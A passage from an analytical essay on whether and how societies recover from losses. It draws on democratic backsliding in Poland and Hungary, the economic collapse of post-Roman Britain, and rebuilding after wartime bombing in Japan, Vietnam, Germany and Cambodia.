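Those totals include autocracies that became harsher and then eased. Nord and Lindberg (2025) report lower rates for countries that were democracies when the decline began. Of the 49 such declines since 1994 whose outcome was known by 2023, 40 ended in the breakdown of democracy. Democracy then returned after 54% of the breakdowns. These reversals came, on average, within five years of the start of the decline.

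Somer and McCoy's *Alarm or Caution?* (2026) is much less encouraging. It finds that only four of the 25 countries where elected governments have gradually eroded democracy since 1990 have reversed the decline. Its sample is narrower than V-Dem's, which also includes democracies that fell to sudden coups. The difference in results may mean that gradual erosion is harder to undo than a coup, perhaps because it leaves behind laws and appointments that look legitimate.

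Even when a democracy recovers, the recovery often doesn't last. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) studied countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994. Within five years of the end of the recovery, nearly 90% had fallen below the level of democracy they had regained. The researchers blame growing international tolerance of autocrats and the lasting effects of authoritarian rule, including repressive laws that are hard to repeal. They also point out that a new government has an incentive to keep the powers its predecessor accumulated.

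The two findings are compatible, because one measures whether democracy returned and the other whether it stayed as strong. Bianchi and colleagues also set a higher standard, requiring a resilient democracy to come back sturdier than before. Their five-year test is probably too strict as a measure of failure. It begins at the end of a recovery, when a country has stopped improving, and some decline from that high point is likely even if the country stays democratic. Still, the test shows that counting U-turns overstates how many losses countries have durably repaired.

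Autocracy doesn't seem to be much more stable than democracy. Chong and Gradstein, in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, examined 202 countries from 1900 to 2024 and found that autocracy's apparent advantage in durability largely disappears once they account for historical composition. Levitsky and Way, in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, argue that many newer democracies have survived partly because authoritarian rule is hard to consolidate where rivals can still compete. Many countries may therefore keep moving between the two, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model predicts.

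### Poland since 2023

Poland is a test of what a new government can undo when its opponents keep some of their positions. The nationalist Law and Justice party governed from 2015 to 2023 and took control of the state broadcaster, the Constitutional Tribunal and the council that nominates judges. In October 2023 it won the most seats but lost its majority, and Donald Tusk formed a coalition government that December. Nord and Lindberg classify Poland as a breakdown averted rather than a U-turn, because the country had remained a democracy.

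The coalition quickly changed whatever ministers could change alone. Within a week the culture minister had replaced the heads of the state broadcaster. When President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, vetoed a bill that included the broadcaster's funding, the minister put the company into liquidation, which kept his managers in charge. In January 2024 the justice minister removed the national prosecutor. The law required the president's consent for a dismissal, so the minister argued that the prosecutor's appointment had never been valid. The European Commission soon cleared the way for up to €137 billion in European funds, largely because of the government's plans for the courts.

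Those plans needed legislation, and most stalled. Overriding a presidential veto takes three-fifths of the votes in the lower house, and the coalition held 248 of the chamber's 460 seats, or 54%. In October 2024 Duda sent the bill to reform the Constitutional Tribunal to the Tribunal itself, whose judges the previous majority had elected. The government had stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings that March, after a resolution of the lower house. Between two and three thousand judges who owed their appointment or promotion to the disputed council continued to decide cases.

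Many of these judges were ordinary professionals who had applied for a post in the only way available. In 2024 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, objected to cancelling their appointments wholesale and asked for some individual assessment. Individual assessment is fairer, but it could take years, and somebody may later challenge any judgment the judges issue in the meantime.

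The coalition had expected a friendlier president in 2025, but Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, won with 50.9% of the vote and vetoed more than a dozen bills before the end of the year. His vetoes are not simply entrenchment, since voters chose him knowing what the government wanted to do. Law and Justice's earlier appointments are a clearer case, because they continued to bind a majority that had campaigned against them.

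### Hungary since April 2026

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had much longer to entrench itself. It won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and used them to write a new constitution. Changing many important laws then required another two-thirds majority. Fidesz also gave its appointees long terms, such as nine years for the chief prosecutor and twelve for constitutional judges. A budget council gained the power to block the annual budget, and the president may dissolve parliament if it has not passed a budget by the end of March.

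Other positions moved outside the state. In 2018 pro-government owners donated more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. In 2021 parliament transferred most state universities to foundations, several of which had Fidesz politicians on their boards.

In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz and won more than two-thirds of the seats, helped by electoral rules that had enlarged Fidesz's majorities in earlier elections. With that majority, parliament can amend the constitution and rewrite the protected laws. Tusk's coalition in Poland never had the votes to make comparable changes. With 60% of the seats, Tisza could have formed a government but would have had to work under most of Orbán's rules.

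The private arrangements are harder to reverse. A new parliament can stop placing state advertising in loyal newspapers, but their owners may have enough money to keep publishing without it. Businessmen who grew rich on public contracts can spend their fortunes on politics whoever is in office, as Acemoglu and Robinson's landowners do. The new government has had less than a year, so it is too early to apply the five-year test that so many recoveries failed to Hungary. A two-thirds majority would also allow Tisza to entrench itself.

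### Which positions can be undone

A reformer who cannot win a supermajority may still recover some institutions by waiting for their members' terms to end, provided that the reformer's side is in office when they do. The judges on Poland's nominating council serve four-year terms, and the latest terms were due to end in 2026, which would let the lower house choose successors without a new law. Court seats take longer to fall vacant, and private fortunes have no term that expires.

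Speed also seems to matter. Nord and Lindberg find that successful reversals tend to come early, often when a united opposition works with civil society and the courts around an election. But these are cases that succeeded, and many failed oppositions may have done the same things. Early reversals may also be common because the rulers involved were weak to begin with.

The cases of the South and Hungary suggest that repair is more likely when reformers can change formal rules and informal power together. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast the South with England after 1688, where Parliament gained authority over the king, and trading monopolies were abolished. Those who had profited from the old order lost their privileges and some of the income they might have used to buy them back. Southern planters lost their slaves but kept their land, and federal troops left before anyone else could protect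 Black voters.

Reformers also have to give up some of the power they win. Tusk's ministers took over a state broadcaster that Law and Justice had used for propaganda, and a government in that position may be tempted to keep control of the broadcaster. The temptation is weakest when the government expects to lose the next election, because its opponents would then inherit any powers it had kept.

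## Economic collapse and slow recovery after Rome

Within about two generations of the end of Roman rule in the early fifth century, people in Britain had largely stopped using coins, making pots on a wheel, building with mortar and living in towns. Some of these practices took centuries to return. Poland and Hungary, by contrast, kept their currencies, builders and shops throughout the struggles over their courts. Because Britain lost customers, skills and the links between trades at about the same time, it is a good example of how such losses reinforce one another, but a poor one for working out which did the most damage.

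### What disappeared and when it returned

In the early fourth century the lowlands of Roman Britain were prosperous. Even small farms used pots from specialised workshops, and one pottery industry in Dorset supplied the forts on Hadrian's Wall, at the other end of the province. The Roman government sent its last large shipments of coins to Britain in about 402. In 407 a rebel emperor took much of the remaining army to Gaul, roughly modern France, and by about 410 Britain no longer had a Roman administration.

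| | Disappeared | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Coins in everyday use | by about 430 | gold coins in the early seventh century, silver pennies in large numbers from about 675 |
| Wheel-made pottery | early fifth century | on a slow wheel about 700, on a fast wheel in the late ninth century |
| Mortared building | early fifth century | churches from about 600 |
| Towns | by about 450 | trading settlements in the seventh century, fortified towns in the late ninth and tenth |

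The dates are approximate, partly because archaeologists rely on coins and pottery to date other remains. A family that lived in a Roman town in 460 with wooden bowls and no money would have left little trace, so the collapse may look more complete than it was.

The towns were already declining before the army left. *Resetting the Urban Network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2014) cites the archaeologist Neil Faulkner, who estimated that the number of occupied rooms in the private buildings of 16 major towns fell by about 90% between the first quarter of the fourth century and the first quarter of the fifth, and reached zero by the middle of the fifth. Even London, York and Canterbury emptied before people returned to them.

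The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argued in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that the economy of post-Roman Britain fell below its level before the Roman conquest, when some southern Britons already struck coins and used wheel-made pots. Robin Fleming's *The Material Fall of Roman Britain* (2021) covers everyday objects, such as nails and cooking pots, and describes people who salvaged old metal because they could no longer get new metal.

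Some skills came back with foreign teachers, as navigation did in Hawaii. In the 670s the nobleman Benedict Biscop founded a monastery at Wearmouth, in north-eastern England, and brought masons from Gaul to build its church in stone. He then sent for glassmakers, who, according to the monk Bede, taught the English their craft. But Gaul had always been a short voyage away, so a shortage of teachers cannot explain two centuries without mortar. Until the Church returned, hardly anyone in Britain both wanted a stone building and could feed the masons while they worked.

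### From army pay to potters

The army had probably been the largest customer in Roman Britain. Michaels and Rauch describe how it helped collect taxes, in goods and in money, and bought supplies from local producers. Farmers who owed tax had to sell part of their harvest at markets, where they could also buy pots and tools. With so many buyers, a potter or smith could work full time at one trade. Merchants could also use the roads that the army needed.

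Suppose a potter must sell 6,000 pots a year to live from the trade and sells 10,000, of which 2,000 go to soldiers and officials, 3,000 to townspeople and 5,000 to farmers. When the soldiers and officials leave, the direct loss is 2,000 sales, which the potter could survive. But many townspeople had earned their living from soldiers, so sales to townspeople fall to 1,500. Farmers no longer need money for taxes, so they go to market less and buy only 3,000. Total sales fall to 4,500, and the potter goes back to farming.

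The potter's carter and fuel supplier then lose a customer, and without them it is harder for anyone else to start a pottery. A potter who has given up gradually loses his skill and trains no apprentices. Forty years later, a local ruler with the silver to pay a potter might not have found one.

The same chain helps to explain why Gaul fared better. Frankish kings took over most of it and kept coinage, written administration and many towns, so specialists still had customers. Britain broke up into small kingdoms, few of which could have supported a large workshop. But the end of army pay cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the decline in Faulkner's towns came earlier. Raids, civil wars and reprisals against the British elite had presumably already reduced the number of customers and their confidence.

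### Pots, cows, wrecks and lead

Historians use "complexity" to mean specialised work and the exchange that supports it. Pottery is the best evidence for its loss, because pots survive in the ground, poor households used them, and archaeologists can often identify the workshop that made them. Pottery is a weaker guide to living standards, because a family that switches from bought pottery to home-made wooden bowls disappears from the record even if it eats as well as before.

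Ward-Perkins also points to animal bones, which suggest that cattle grew larger under Roman rule and later shrank below their pre-Roman size. But size depends on what farmers want as well as on how well they feed their animals. Large oxen suit a farmer who ploughs heavy land or sells meat to a town, but a family that only feeds itself may sensibly choose a smaller cow.

A. J. Parker's 1992 catalogue lists more than a thousand ancient shipwrecks in the Mediterranean and the Roman provinces, most of them from the last two centuries BC and the first two AD. Later wrecks are much rarer, partly because merchants switched from clay jars, which form a mound that divers can spot, to wooden barrels, which rot away. The catalogue also provides little evidence about Britain, because most of the wrecks lie in the Mediterranean.

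Lead in Greenland ice provides a continuous record of European emissions. Roman smelters extracted silver from lead ore, and the wind carried some of the fumes to the Arctic, where they fell with the snow. In *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues*, McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018) measured about a dozen samples for each year of an ice core and dated the layers to within a year or two. They estimate that emissions at the height of the empire were nearly four times those of the last decades of the Roman Republic. Emissions plunged in the 160s, when the Antonine plague broke out, and the first major recovery came around 750. Wilson says the gap lasted more than 500 years in Oxford Faculty of Classics' *Lead pollution in Greenland ice shows rise and fall*.

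The dates in this record do not match Rome's fall, though people sometimes treat it as a graph of that fall. Lead fell more than two centuries before Britain left the empire, and its lowest point after 900 BC was in the third century AD. Anyone who had only the ice would date the collapse to the 250s and miss Britain's prosperity in the early 300s. Much of the mismatch arose because the government needed less new silver. By the late third century it had reduced the silver in its main coin to under 4%, and afterwards it relied mostly on gold and copper alloy.

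The amount of lead in the ice also depends on where the mines were. McConnell and colleagues calculate that a tonne of lead released in one German district east of the Rhine would leave up to five times as much in the ice as a tonne released in southern Spain. Emissions could therefore appear to fall just because mining moved. The conversion from lead in the ice to emissions is also uncertain by a factor of two.

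The date of recovery depends on how long a recovery must last to count. In *Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth in medieval silver production*, McConnell, Chellman and colleagues (2019) combined 13 Arctic ice cores and found a long rise in lead pollution from about 625. Between about 740 and 785, pollution grew four- to sixfold and passed the level of the early Roman Empire for the first time, probably because of mines such as Melle in western France. It then dropped sharply between 815 and 835. In *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, Delile, Dendievel and colleagues (2026) used other detailed records to date the return to early Roman levels to around 1200.

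Delile and colleagues also built their own index from 19 peat bogs. It counts how many known ore samples the lead in each piece of peat resembles, so it is only an indirect guide to the amount of mining. The index falls from about 63 in the late Roman period to 42 in the years 500 to 1000, then rises to 91 and 130 in the next two periods. Because it gives one figure for 500 to 1000, it doesn't show the low of the sixth century or the boom of the eighth. Coverage is also uneven. Longman, Ersek and Veres (2020), in *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution*, note that few long records exist for south-eastern Europe, despite its rich mines.

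### Metalworking at Aldborough

These continental records cannot show conclusively what happened in Britain. In *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700*, Loveluck, Millett and colleagues (2025) looked for local evidence in a sediment core from an old river channel 500 metres from a Roman town in Yorkshire. People had worked iron in the town on a large scale, and there were lead mines in the nearby hills. Metal pollution settled on the mud year after year, so changes in the metal concentration along the core are a rough record of local industry.

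Loveluck and colleagues found no sudden end to metalworking around 410. Iron pollution dipped slightly in the early to middle fifth century and then rose until the middle of the sixth. Lead pollution was already low and followed a similar path. Pollution from all the metals fell sharply in the second half of the sixth century, which may reflect the epidemics of that time. Iron pollution recovered in the early seventh century, and by about 900 it was more than double its level in the later Middle Ages.

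This evidence leads them to reject Fleming's picture of a total economic collapse and propose that "islands" of metalworkers survived. Written records support their reading of the later layers, because the pollution falls and rises with documented slumps and booms in lead mining after 1100.

The older layers are harder to date because one radiocarbon result does not fit the rest. For the period before about 1100, the researchers trust only trends that last several decades. Each two-centimetre slice of mud covers about 30 years on average, so a stoppage lasting one generation after 410 could easily be blurred or misdated.

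The Aldborough smiths also may not have been smelting fresh ore in the fifth century. Iron and arsenic levels rise and fall together where people smelt fresh iron ore, and at Aldborough they do so only from the early sixth century. Some of the earlier iron pollution could have come from smiths reworking Roman scrap, much as Fleming describes. The core is good evidence that metalworking continued in one place, but weaker evidence that the supply of new iron continued.

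The headline of Antiquity's *Britain's economy did not collapse after the Romans left* (2025), the journal's announcement of the study, is too strong, because a smithy could keep working in Yorkshire while coins, towns and wheel-made pots disappeared. The study is still evidence against the idea that every specialised trade had to fail once the Roman state had gone. Farmers and warriors still needed iron, so smiths may have kept enough customers where potters did not.

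### Towns that moved and towns that stayed

Michaels and Rauch compare Britain and France to study what happens when a whole network of towns disappears. Roman towns in Britain and northern France had been similar in size and purpose. But Britain had no functioning towns between about 450 and 600, while many French towns shrank but survived.

Between 700 and 1700, a town in France was about 20 to 40 times as likely to stand near a Roman town site as near any other spot. In Britain it was only 7 to 13 times as likely. The difference has lasted, with 16 of France's 20 largest cities near Roman town sites, compared with three of Britain's, according to the Economic History Society's *BAD LOCATIONS* (2018).

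The best places for towns had changed in the meantime. The Romans had built many towns along roads, which the army needed in all weathers. Medieval roads were generally worse, and Scandinavian shipbuilders had developed seagoing vessels shallow enough to sail up rivers. In Britain the share of towns on the coast or a navigable river rose from 52% in Roman times to 77% by the twelfth century, while in France it fell slightly, from 54% to 51%.

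Their model explains why French towns did not follow the trade. Suppose that a site on the coast adds 2 to what a trader can earn, and that working in an established town adds 5. If the town is inland, each trader earns 3 more by staying there than by moving to an empty shore. If they all moved together, each would gain 7 instead of 5, but nobody gains by going first. If the town is abandoned, the advantage of staying disappears, and people who later want a town would do better to build it on the coast.

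Between 1200 and 1700, towns stayed put about equally well in Britain and France, which suggests that British towns were not simply more mobile than French ones. Roman towns in France that had a bishop in the fourth century were more likely to survive than those without one, which were about as unlikely to survive as Roman towns in Britain. A bishop and his household kept people and money in a town even if its location no longer suited trade.

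Staying put seems to have slowed towns' growth. In both countries, towns that had access to the sea in 1200 grew almost 10% faster per century until 1800, a total lead of more than 70%. Michaels and Rauch calculate that if every sizeable French town had had such access, the towns' total population in 1800 would have been 23 to 29% higher. The abstract of the published version, *Resetting the urban network*, concludes that "history trapped many French towns in suboptimal locations". Germany's air hub, by contrast, settled in a city that served passengers about as well as the old one.

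The researchers warn that the link between sea access and growth may not be causal. Their estimated total may also be too high, because some of the extra townspeople might have come from other French towns. The result does not mean that the collapse was good for Britain, which went without towns for about 150 years and had a smaller urban population than France until the Industrial Revolution. The better sites only partly made up for the loss, and their benefits came centuries after the people who lost their towns had died.

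### Did people live worse?

Many historians dislike the word "collapse". Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) presented the centuries from 150 to 750 as a time of religious and cultural creativity, and many later writers have preferred the word "transformation". This view is strongest for the eastern Mediterranean, where great cities flourished long after 410. Brown and Ward-Perkins are often describing different places and different things, and the rise of new forms of monastic life is compatible with the loss of tiled roofs.

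Chris Wickham examined the economic evidence region by region in *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005) and found that Britain's economy became simpler than almost any other in the former empire. He also stressed that peasants had paid for the old complexity through the taxes and rents that supported the army, the towns and the villas. Where the state and the great landowners lost power, peasants could keep more of what they grew.

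Suppose a farmer under Roman rule harvests 100 sacks of grain, pays 35 in tax and rent, trades 10 for pots and tools, and eats or stores the other 55. A century later, a descendant with worse tools harvests 80 sacks, gives 15 to a local chief and has nobody to trade with, which leaves 65 to eat. Output has fallen by a fifth and the economy has lost almost all its complexity, but the family has more food. Whether it is better off depends on how much it misses the pots and tools, and on whether anyone protects it from raiders.

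There is some skeletal evidence for the lighter burden. Charlotte Roberts and Margaret Cox (2003) found that men in early medieval England were on average about three centimetres taller than men in Roman Britain. Height partly reflects childhood diet and disease, but many of the tall men were descended from immigrants from across the North Sea, so ancestry may explain part of the difference. If the population had fallen, the survivors may also have eaten better because there were fewer of them, which would not justify the loss of population.

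Most of the farmland seems to have stayed in use. In *The Fields of Britannia* (2015), Stephen Rippon, Chris Smart and Ben Pears studied pollen from across Roman Britain and found little sign that forest had taken over the lowland fields. A total failure of the food supply is therefore unlikely, though pollen cannot show how large the harvests were or who ate them.

Recovering welfare is therefore different from recovering complexity. A hand-made pot cooks porridge as well as a wheel-made one, so a household could make what it needed for cooking without a pottery industry. But households can't maintain bridges, mint trusted coins or import medicines without specialists, so a society that has lost its complexity has to do without these things even if its farmers eat well.

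### Output, complexity and the empire

Of Britain's economic losses, total output probably took the longest to recover, because it depends on population. Estimates of the fourth-century population range from about two million to nearly four million, and England had perhaps two million people in 1086. On those figures, total output passed its Roman peak in the twelfth or thirteenth century. Output per person could have recovered much earlier, or may have fallen only a little, but no one has the data to measure it.

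Economic complexity returned piece by piece. Trades often revived after a new buyer appeared, such as the Church for stone buildings or overseas merchants for the goods of the trading settlements. The revived economy also differed from the Roman one. English kings minted silver pennies, whereas Roman emperors had supplied small change in bronze, and the new towns stood in different places.

The western empire itself never came back. Armies from Constantinople retook Italy and North Africa in the sixth century, and the pope crowned Charlemagne emperor in 800, but neither restoration lasted on a scale close to Rome's. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel estimates that Rome at its height ruled about four-fifths of Europe's people, a share that no later state has come close to holding for long. He argues that this failure to rebuild the empire eventually helped Europe,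 because rival states competed for trade and talent, and a thinker or merchant persecuted by one ruler could move to another state. China, where dynasties repeatedly rebuilt a single empire, had less of this competition.

If Scheidel is right, the most permanent loss was also the most beneficial. His argument is hard to test because history offers only a few large regions to compare, and they differ in many other ways. The rivalry he credits with the benefits also produced centuries of war. The benefits he describes took more than a thousand years to appear, so they don't show that Britons at the time gained from the collapse, or that a modern collapse would turn out well.

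### The limits of a single case

Gaul is the best available comparison for Britain, but unlike Britain it had a single dynasty over most of its territory, bishops in its towns, and a land route to Italy. Comparing the two therefore cannot separate the effect of losing army pay from the effects of war, political division or lost skills.

Modern societies should recover faster than Roman Britain did, because they have printed instructions, far more trained people and quick access to teachers abroad. But the initial loss would be more dangerous. Most Romano-Britons were farmers who could feed themselves when trade stopped, while most people in a modern city could not.

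British recovery also depended on neighbours that had suffered less. Biscop could hire masons because churches in Gaul had kept masons employed, and English potters and moneyers had continental examples to copy. Britain's dates therefore show how long recovery took after a regional collapse, with working economies still nearby. A modern country with many such neighbours may recover faster, but recovery may take longer if a loss affects all of them at once.

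## Losses that societies repaired quickly

Britain went without towns for about 150 years after Roman rule. By contrast, Japan rebuilt its cities within about twenty years of the Second World War, although American bombing had destroyed nearly half the buildings in the 66 cities it targeted. Vietnam's most heavily bombed districts also caught up with the rest of the country. Any account of lasting losses has to explain these recoveries, which happened largely because of what the bombs left intact.

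### Japanese cities after the bombing

The bombing of Japan killed about 300,000 people and left 40% of the residents of the targeted cities homeless. A raid on Tokyo one night in March 1945 burned 16 square miles and killed at least 80,000. Yet about 80% of Japan's larger cities suffered almost no damage. American planners spared Kyoto because they feared that destroying a historic city would stiffen Japanese resistance, and Sapporo was largely out of range.

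Davis and Weinstein used this variation in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* to test whether a large temporary shock permanently changes the relative sizes of cities. They studied the 303 cities with more than 30,000 people in 1925. They used each city's deaths and destroyed buildings to estimate how much the bombing had changed its population by 1947, then measured how much of that change later growth reversed.

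After allowing for pre-war growth, they found that the typical city had made up 76% of its lost growth by 1960 and all of it by 1965. A city that the bombing had left 20% smaller than expected in 1947 would have been about 5% smaller than expected in 1960. The 1965 estimate has a wide margin of error, about 70% to 135%, so some of the gap may have remained.

Government money for reconstruction accounts for less than one percentage point of the population growth of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki between 1947 and 1960, when these cities grew by 55 to 96%.

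The cities recovered quickly partly because most of the missing residents were alive. In the cities with any casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of the population, and many of the people who had fled came home. Even Hiroshima returned to its pre-war growth trend, though a little later than other cities. The atomic bomb had immediately killed at least a fifth of its people, and other Japanese people avoided the survivors for fear of radiation.

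Davis and Weinstein conclude that people returned because of the sites themselves. Bombing does not remove advantages such as a harbour or a river plain, and these advantages seem to last. When the 39 regions in their historical data are ranked by population density, the rankings for the years 725 and 1998 have a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Most of the Japanese refugees were away for a few years at most, and no other city had time to build homes and factories for them. Frankfurt, by contrast, had four decades to build terminals and attract routes before Berlin became available again, and Germany's air hub stayed in Frankfurt.

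Comparing cities with one another cannot show how much Japan as a whole lost in the war, because their relative sizes could have returned to normal even if every city had stayed poor. Output per person passed its pre-war level in the mid-1950s, which suggests that the country did recover.

### Vietnamese districts

Vietnam was much poorer than Japan and suffered heavier bombing. The United States dropped at least three times as many tons of bombs on Indochina as it had dropped in all of the Second World War. About 70% of the bombs that fell on Vietnam hit a tenth of its districts. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

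Vietnam was so poor that American bombing might have pushed it into a poverty trap, in which people have too little left to save and rebuild. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, looked for such traps in 584 districts. American commanders may have favoured poor or remote areas as targets, which would distort a simple comparison of heavily and lightly bombed districts. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border between North and South, to estimate the effects of bombing. Fighting was heaviest near the border, and American and Soviet negotiators had chosen its location in 1954 for reasons unrelated to the local economy.

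By this method, a district with average bombing had a 1999 poverty rate 0.8 percentage points higher than an unbombed district's. The plausible range runs from 1.9 points lower to 3.5 points higher, and the average poverty rate was 41%, so any lasting effect was small. The more heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but their consumption then grew faster, and the gap had disappeared by 2002. Quang Tri may be an exception, because poverty there remained high.

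*Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"* (2023) corrects an error that had placed every district about two degrees too far north. The correction changed the estimates only modestly.

Nobody can say exactly how long the recovery took, because there are hardly any local economic data for the 1970s and 1980s. The comparison also leaves out any loss the whole country shared. Suppose two districts each produce 100 and bombing reduces one to 60. If the government then taxes the richer district to help the poorer one until both have 80, a study of the gap between them would find no effect, although both are a fifth poorer than before the bombing.

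Something like this may have happened, because by 1985 the heavily bombed provinces received 50% more state investment per person than the others. Miguel and Roland note that Thailand's income per person in 2005 was more than two and a half times Vietnam's. They treat this as only suggestive, since the two countries differed in many other ways.

In Vietnam, organisation survived the bombing better than buildings did. Up to half a million people in the North worked on repairs. Teachers and pupils dispersed into small groups when classrooms became targets, and by 1999 literacy was no lower in heavily bombed districts than in others. Joan Barceló has claimed that Vietnamese who lived through the bombing became more active in civic life. Edmund Malesky and Trung-Anh Nguyen argue that errors invalidate this result, according to *Erratum*, a notice in the replication journal JCRE.

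### Lost buildings and lost scientists

The studies of Japan and Vietnam compare damaged places with undamaged ones, so they cannot show whether losing skilled people would have done more lasting harm. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings on German science. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or politically unwelcome, about 15% of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities. Some departments lost more than half of their scientists and others lost none. A decade later, Allied bombs wrecked some university buildings and missed others.

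Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. If the effects grow in proportion, losing 40% of its buildings and equipment would have reduced a department's output as much as losing 10% of its scientists.

The bombed departments had caught up by the early 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost half a century after the dismissals. The loss of star scientists did by far the most harm, because successful scientists want to work near each other and a department without its star was less likely to attract another.

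This is the best direct evidence that losing people does more lasting damage than losing buildings. However, post-war Germany spent heavily on reconstruction and made much less effort to bring the exiles back, so the contrast partly reflects what it chose to repair. By the time the universities could have invited them, many of them had settled into jobs in the United States or Britain. The study also compares departments with one another, so the gap between them overstates the loss to German physics if talented physicists avoided weakened departments but went to other German universities.

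### Cambodia after 1979

In Cambodia, a single government destroyed people, records and organisations together. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled from April 1975 to January 1979, emptied the towns, abolished money and private property, and closed most schools. Between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's nearly eight million people died. Most teachers had died or fled, and by most counts only about 50 of roughly 500 doctors remained.

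Vietnamese troops drove the Khmer Rouge from power, and the government they installed had to restart almost everything. The dates in the table are approximate.

| Function | What returned, and when |
|---|---|
| Primary schooling | close to a million children in class by 1980 |
| Money | a new national currency in 1980, after about a year of trading in rice, gold and foreign notes |
| Population | back to its 1975 level in the second half of the 1980s |
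| Private land ownership | legal again for homes from 1989, with mass registration of titles from 2002 |
| Rice harvest | above its late-1960s level by about 2000 |
| Independent courts | not yet restored |

Cambodia's schools reopened quickly because the government accepted almost anyone who could read as a teacher. Attendance therefore recovered long before the quality of teaching did. Doctors were harder to replace than teachers. The medical faculty reopened within about a year with Vietnamese teachers, but its students needed years to qualify. The new currency circulated, but many Cambodians never fully trusted it, and they still keep most of their bank savings in US dollars.

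The Khmer Rouge's destruction of organisations does not explain all of the slowest recoveries. Fighting continued until the late 1990s, and Western governments withheld development aid for most of the 1980s because Vietnam was occupying Cambodia. The party that has governed since 1979 has had little reason to make judges independent, so its entrenchment may explain the courts' slow recovery as much as the shortage of lawyers does.

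Cambodia is evidence that a society can recover from losing its skilled people and its organisations. Its economy grew by about 7% a year from the late 1990s until the pandemic, one of the fastest rates in the world. But that growth began roughly two decades after 1979, when people who had been thirty that year were approaching fifty.

### What people still had when they rebuilt

In Japan and Vietnam, most of the people with the necessary skills survived and stayed close to the work. Part of Hiroshima's tram network was running three days after the atomic bomb because enough drivers and engineers were left to repair and operate a line.

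Japan also kept its administration. The American occupation governed through existing ministries and town halls, which could still collect taxes and settle disputes over who owned a burnt-out plot. In Cambodia, by contrast, the Khmer Rouge had destroyed the land records, so people returning to Phnom Penh moved into empty houses, and later governments refused to recognise ownership claims from before 1979.

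Outside aid also helped. The United States gave Japan about $2 billion during the occupation, mostly in food and raw materials. Most of this aid was not reserved for damaged places, so it does not explain why the bombed cities caught up with the others, though it may have mattered more for the country's overall recovery.

Residents of bombed cities also had an unusually strong wish to rebuild. Everyone could see what was missing, and most wanted the same streets, schools and workshops back. Miguel and Roland suggest that Vietnam's long struggle against foreign powers created a nationalism that the government could draw on for reconstruction. They warn that civil wars, which are far more common today, may divide the people who would have to rebuild together.

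A soft loss usually leaves the buildings, the property records and most of the administration in place, but it removes the skilled people and the desire to restore the old function. When a country closes its food inspectorate, the offices and laboratories may still be standing, but the inspectors take other jobs and many voters don't notice the loss. A soft loss also attracts no outside aid, because it produces no obvious emergency.

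An agency can hire new staff within a few years if the rest of the state still works, as the two relocated research agencies in the US Department of Agriculture did. It is harder for outsiders to create the will to rebuild. Congress has not revived its Office of Technology Assessment, although it could have done so at almost any time since 1995 for a tiny fraction of the cost of rebuilding Hiroshima.

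### Places that left no data

Researchers can measure recovery only where somebody kept records, and countries that recover are more likely to keep them. Miguel and Roland raise this problem themselves. Vietnam, Japan and Germany have good local statistics, while Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo do not.

The bias could be large. Suppose 100 regions suffer a disaster and half recover. If all 50 recovered regions have usable data but only 10 of the others do, researchers will find that 50 out of 60, or 83%, recovered.

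Davis and Weinstein largely avoided survivorship bias within Japan because they chose cities by their size in 1925, when no one knew which would survive. A study that started from a list of today's cities could miss a place like Agdam, in Azerbaijan. Agdam had nearly 30,000 residents when Armenian forces captured it in 1993, and looters then stripped the buildings for materials. The former residents wanted to return, but a military front line kept them out for 27 years. Reconstruction began only after Azerbaijan regained the area in 2020.

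### Where the contrast breaks down

The evidence supports the claim that societies can usually replace buildings within a generation if they keep their skilled people and a working administration. It gives less support to the claim that organisational losses are always slow to repair. Many of the democracies that recovered did so within about five years, and a bombed city may lose an organisation along with the building that housed it.

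Physical destruction can also cause a lasting loss of skill. The economist Akbulut-Yuksel found that school-age German children during the war later earned about 6% less on average because of the destruction in their cities. The main reasons seem to have been ruined schools and missing teachers. The cities had new classrooms long before these children retired, but few of the children could go back to make up the missed years.

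Some physical damage also continues after the bombing ends. Riaño and Valencia's *Apocalypse Laos* notes that studies of Japan, Germany and Vietnam found no lasting economic harm, but it finds lasting harm in Laos, which American planes bombed from 1964 to 1973. Many of the cluster bombs failed to explode and are still in the soil, so farmers risk setting one off when they plough new land, as do builders when they dig foundations. The Laotians kept their farming skills and their wish to use the land, but clearing the remaining bombs will take many decades at the recent pace.

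## How to judge that a loss has become practically irreversible

The estimate that Laos needs many decades to clear its bombs assumes that clearance continues at the recent pace. Judging any loss to be practically irreversible requires a similar assumption, because it means predicting what people will do as well as what they could do. Climate scientists, doctors and ecologists all have rules for calling a change irreversible, and a test for social losses can use parts of each.

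### Rules from climate science, medicine and ecology

The time limit comes from climate science, where the IPCC's *Glossary* compares how long natural recovery takes with a "time scale of interest". Carbon dioxide is a clear case, because 15 to 40% of a pulse of the gas stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. Because the definition considers only natural recovery, the increase would count as irreversible even if governments could afford machines to remove the gas.

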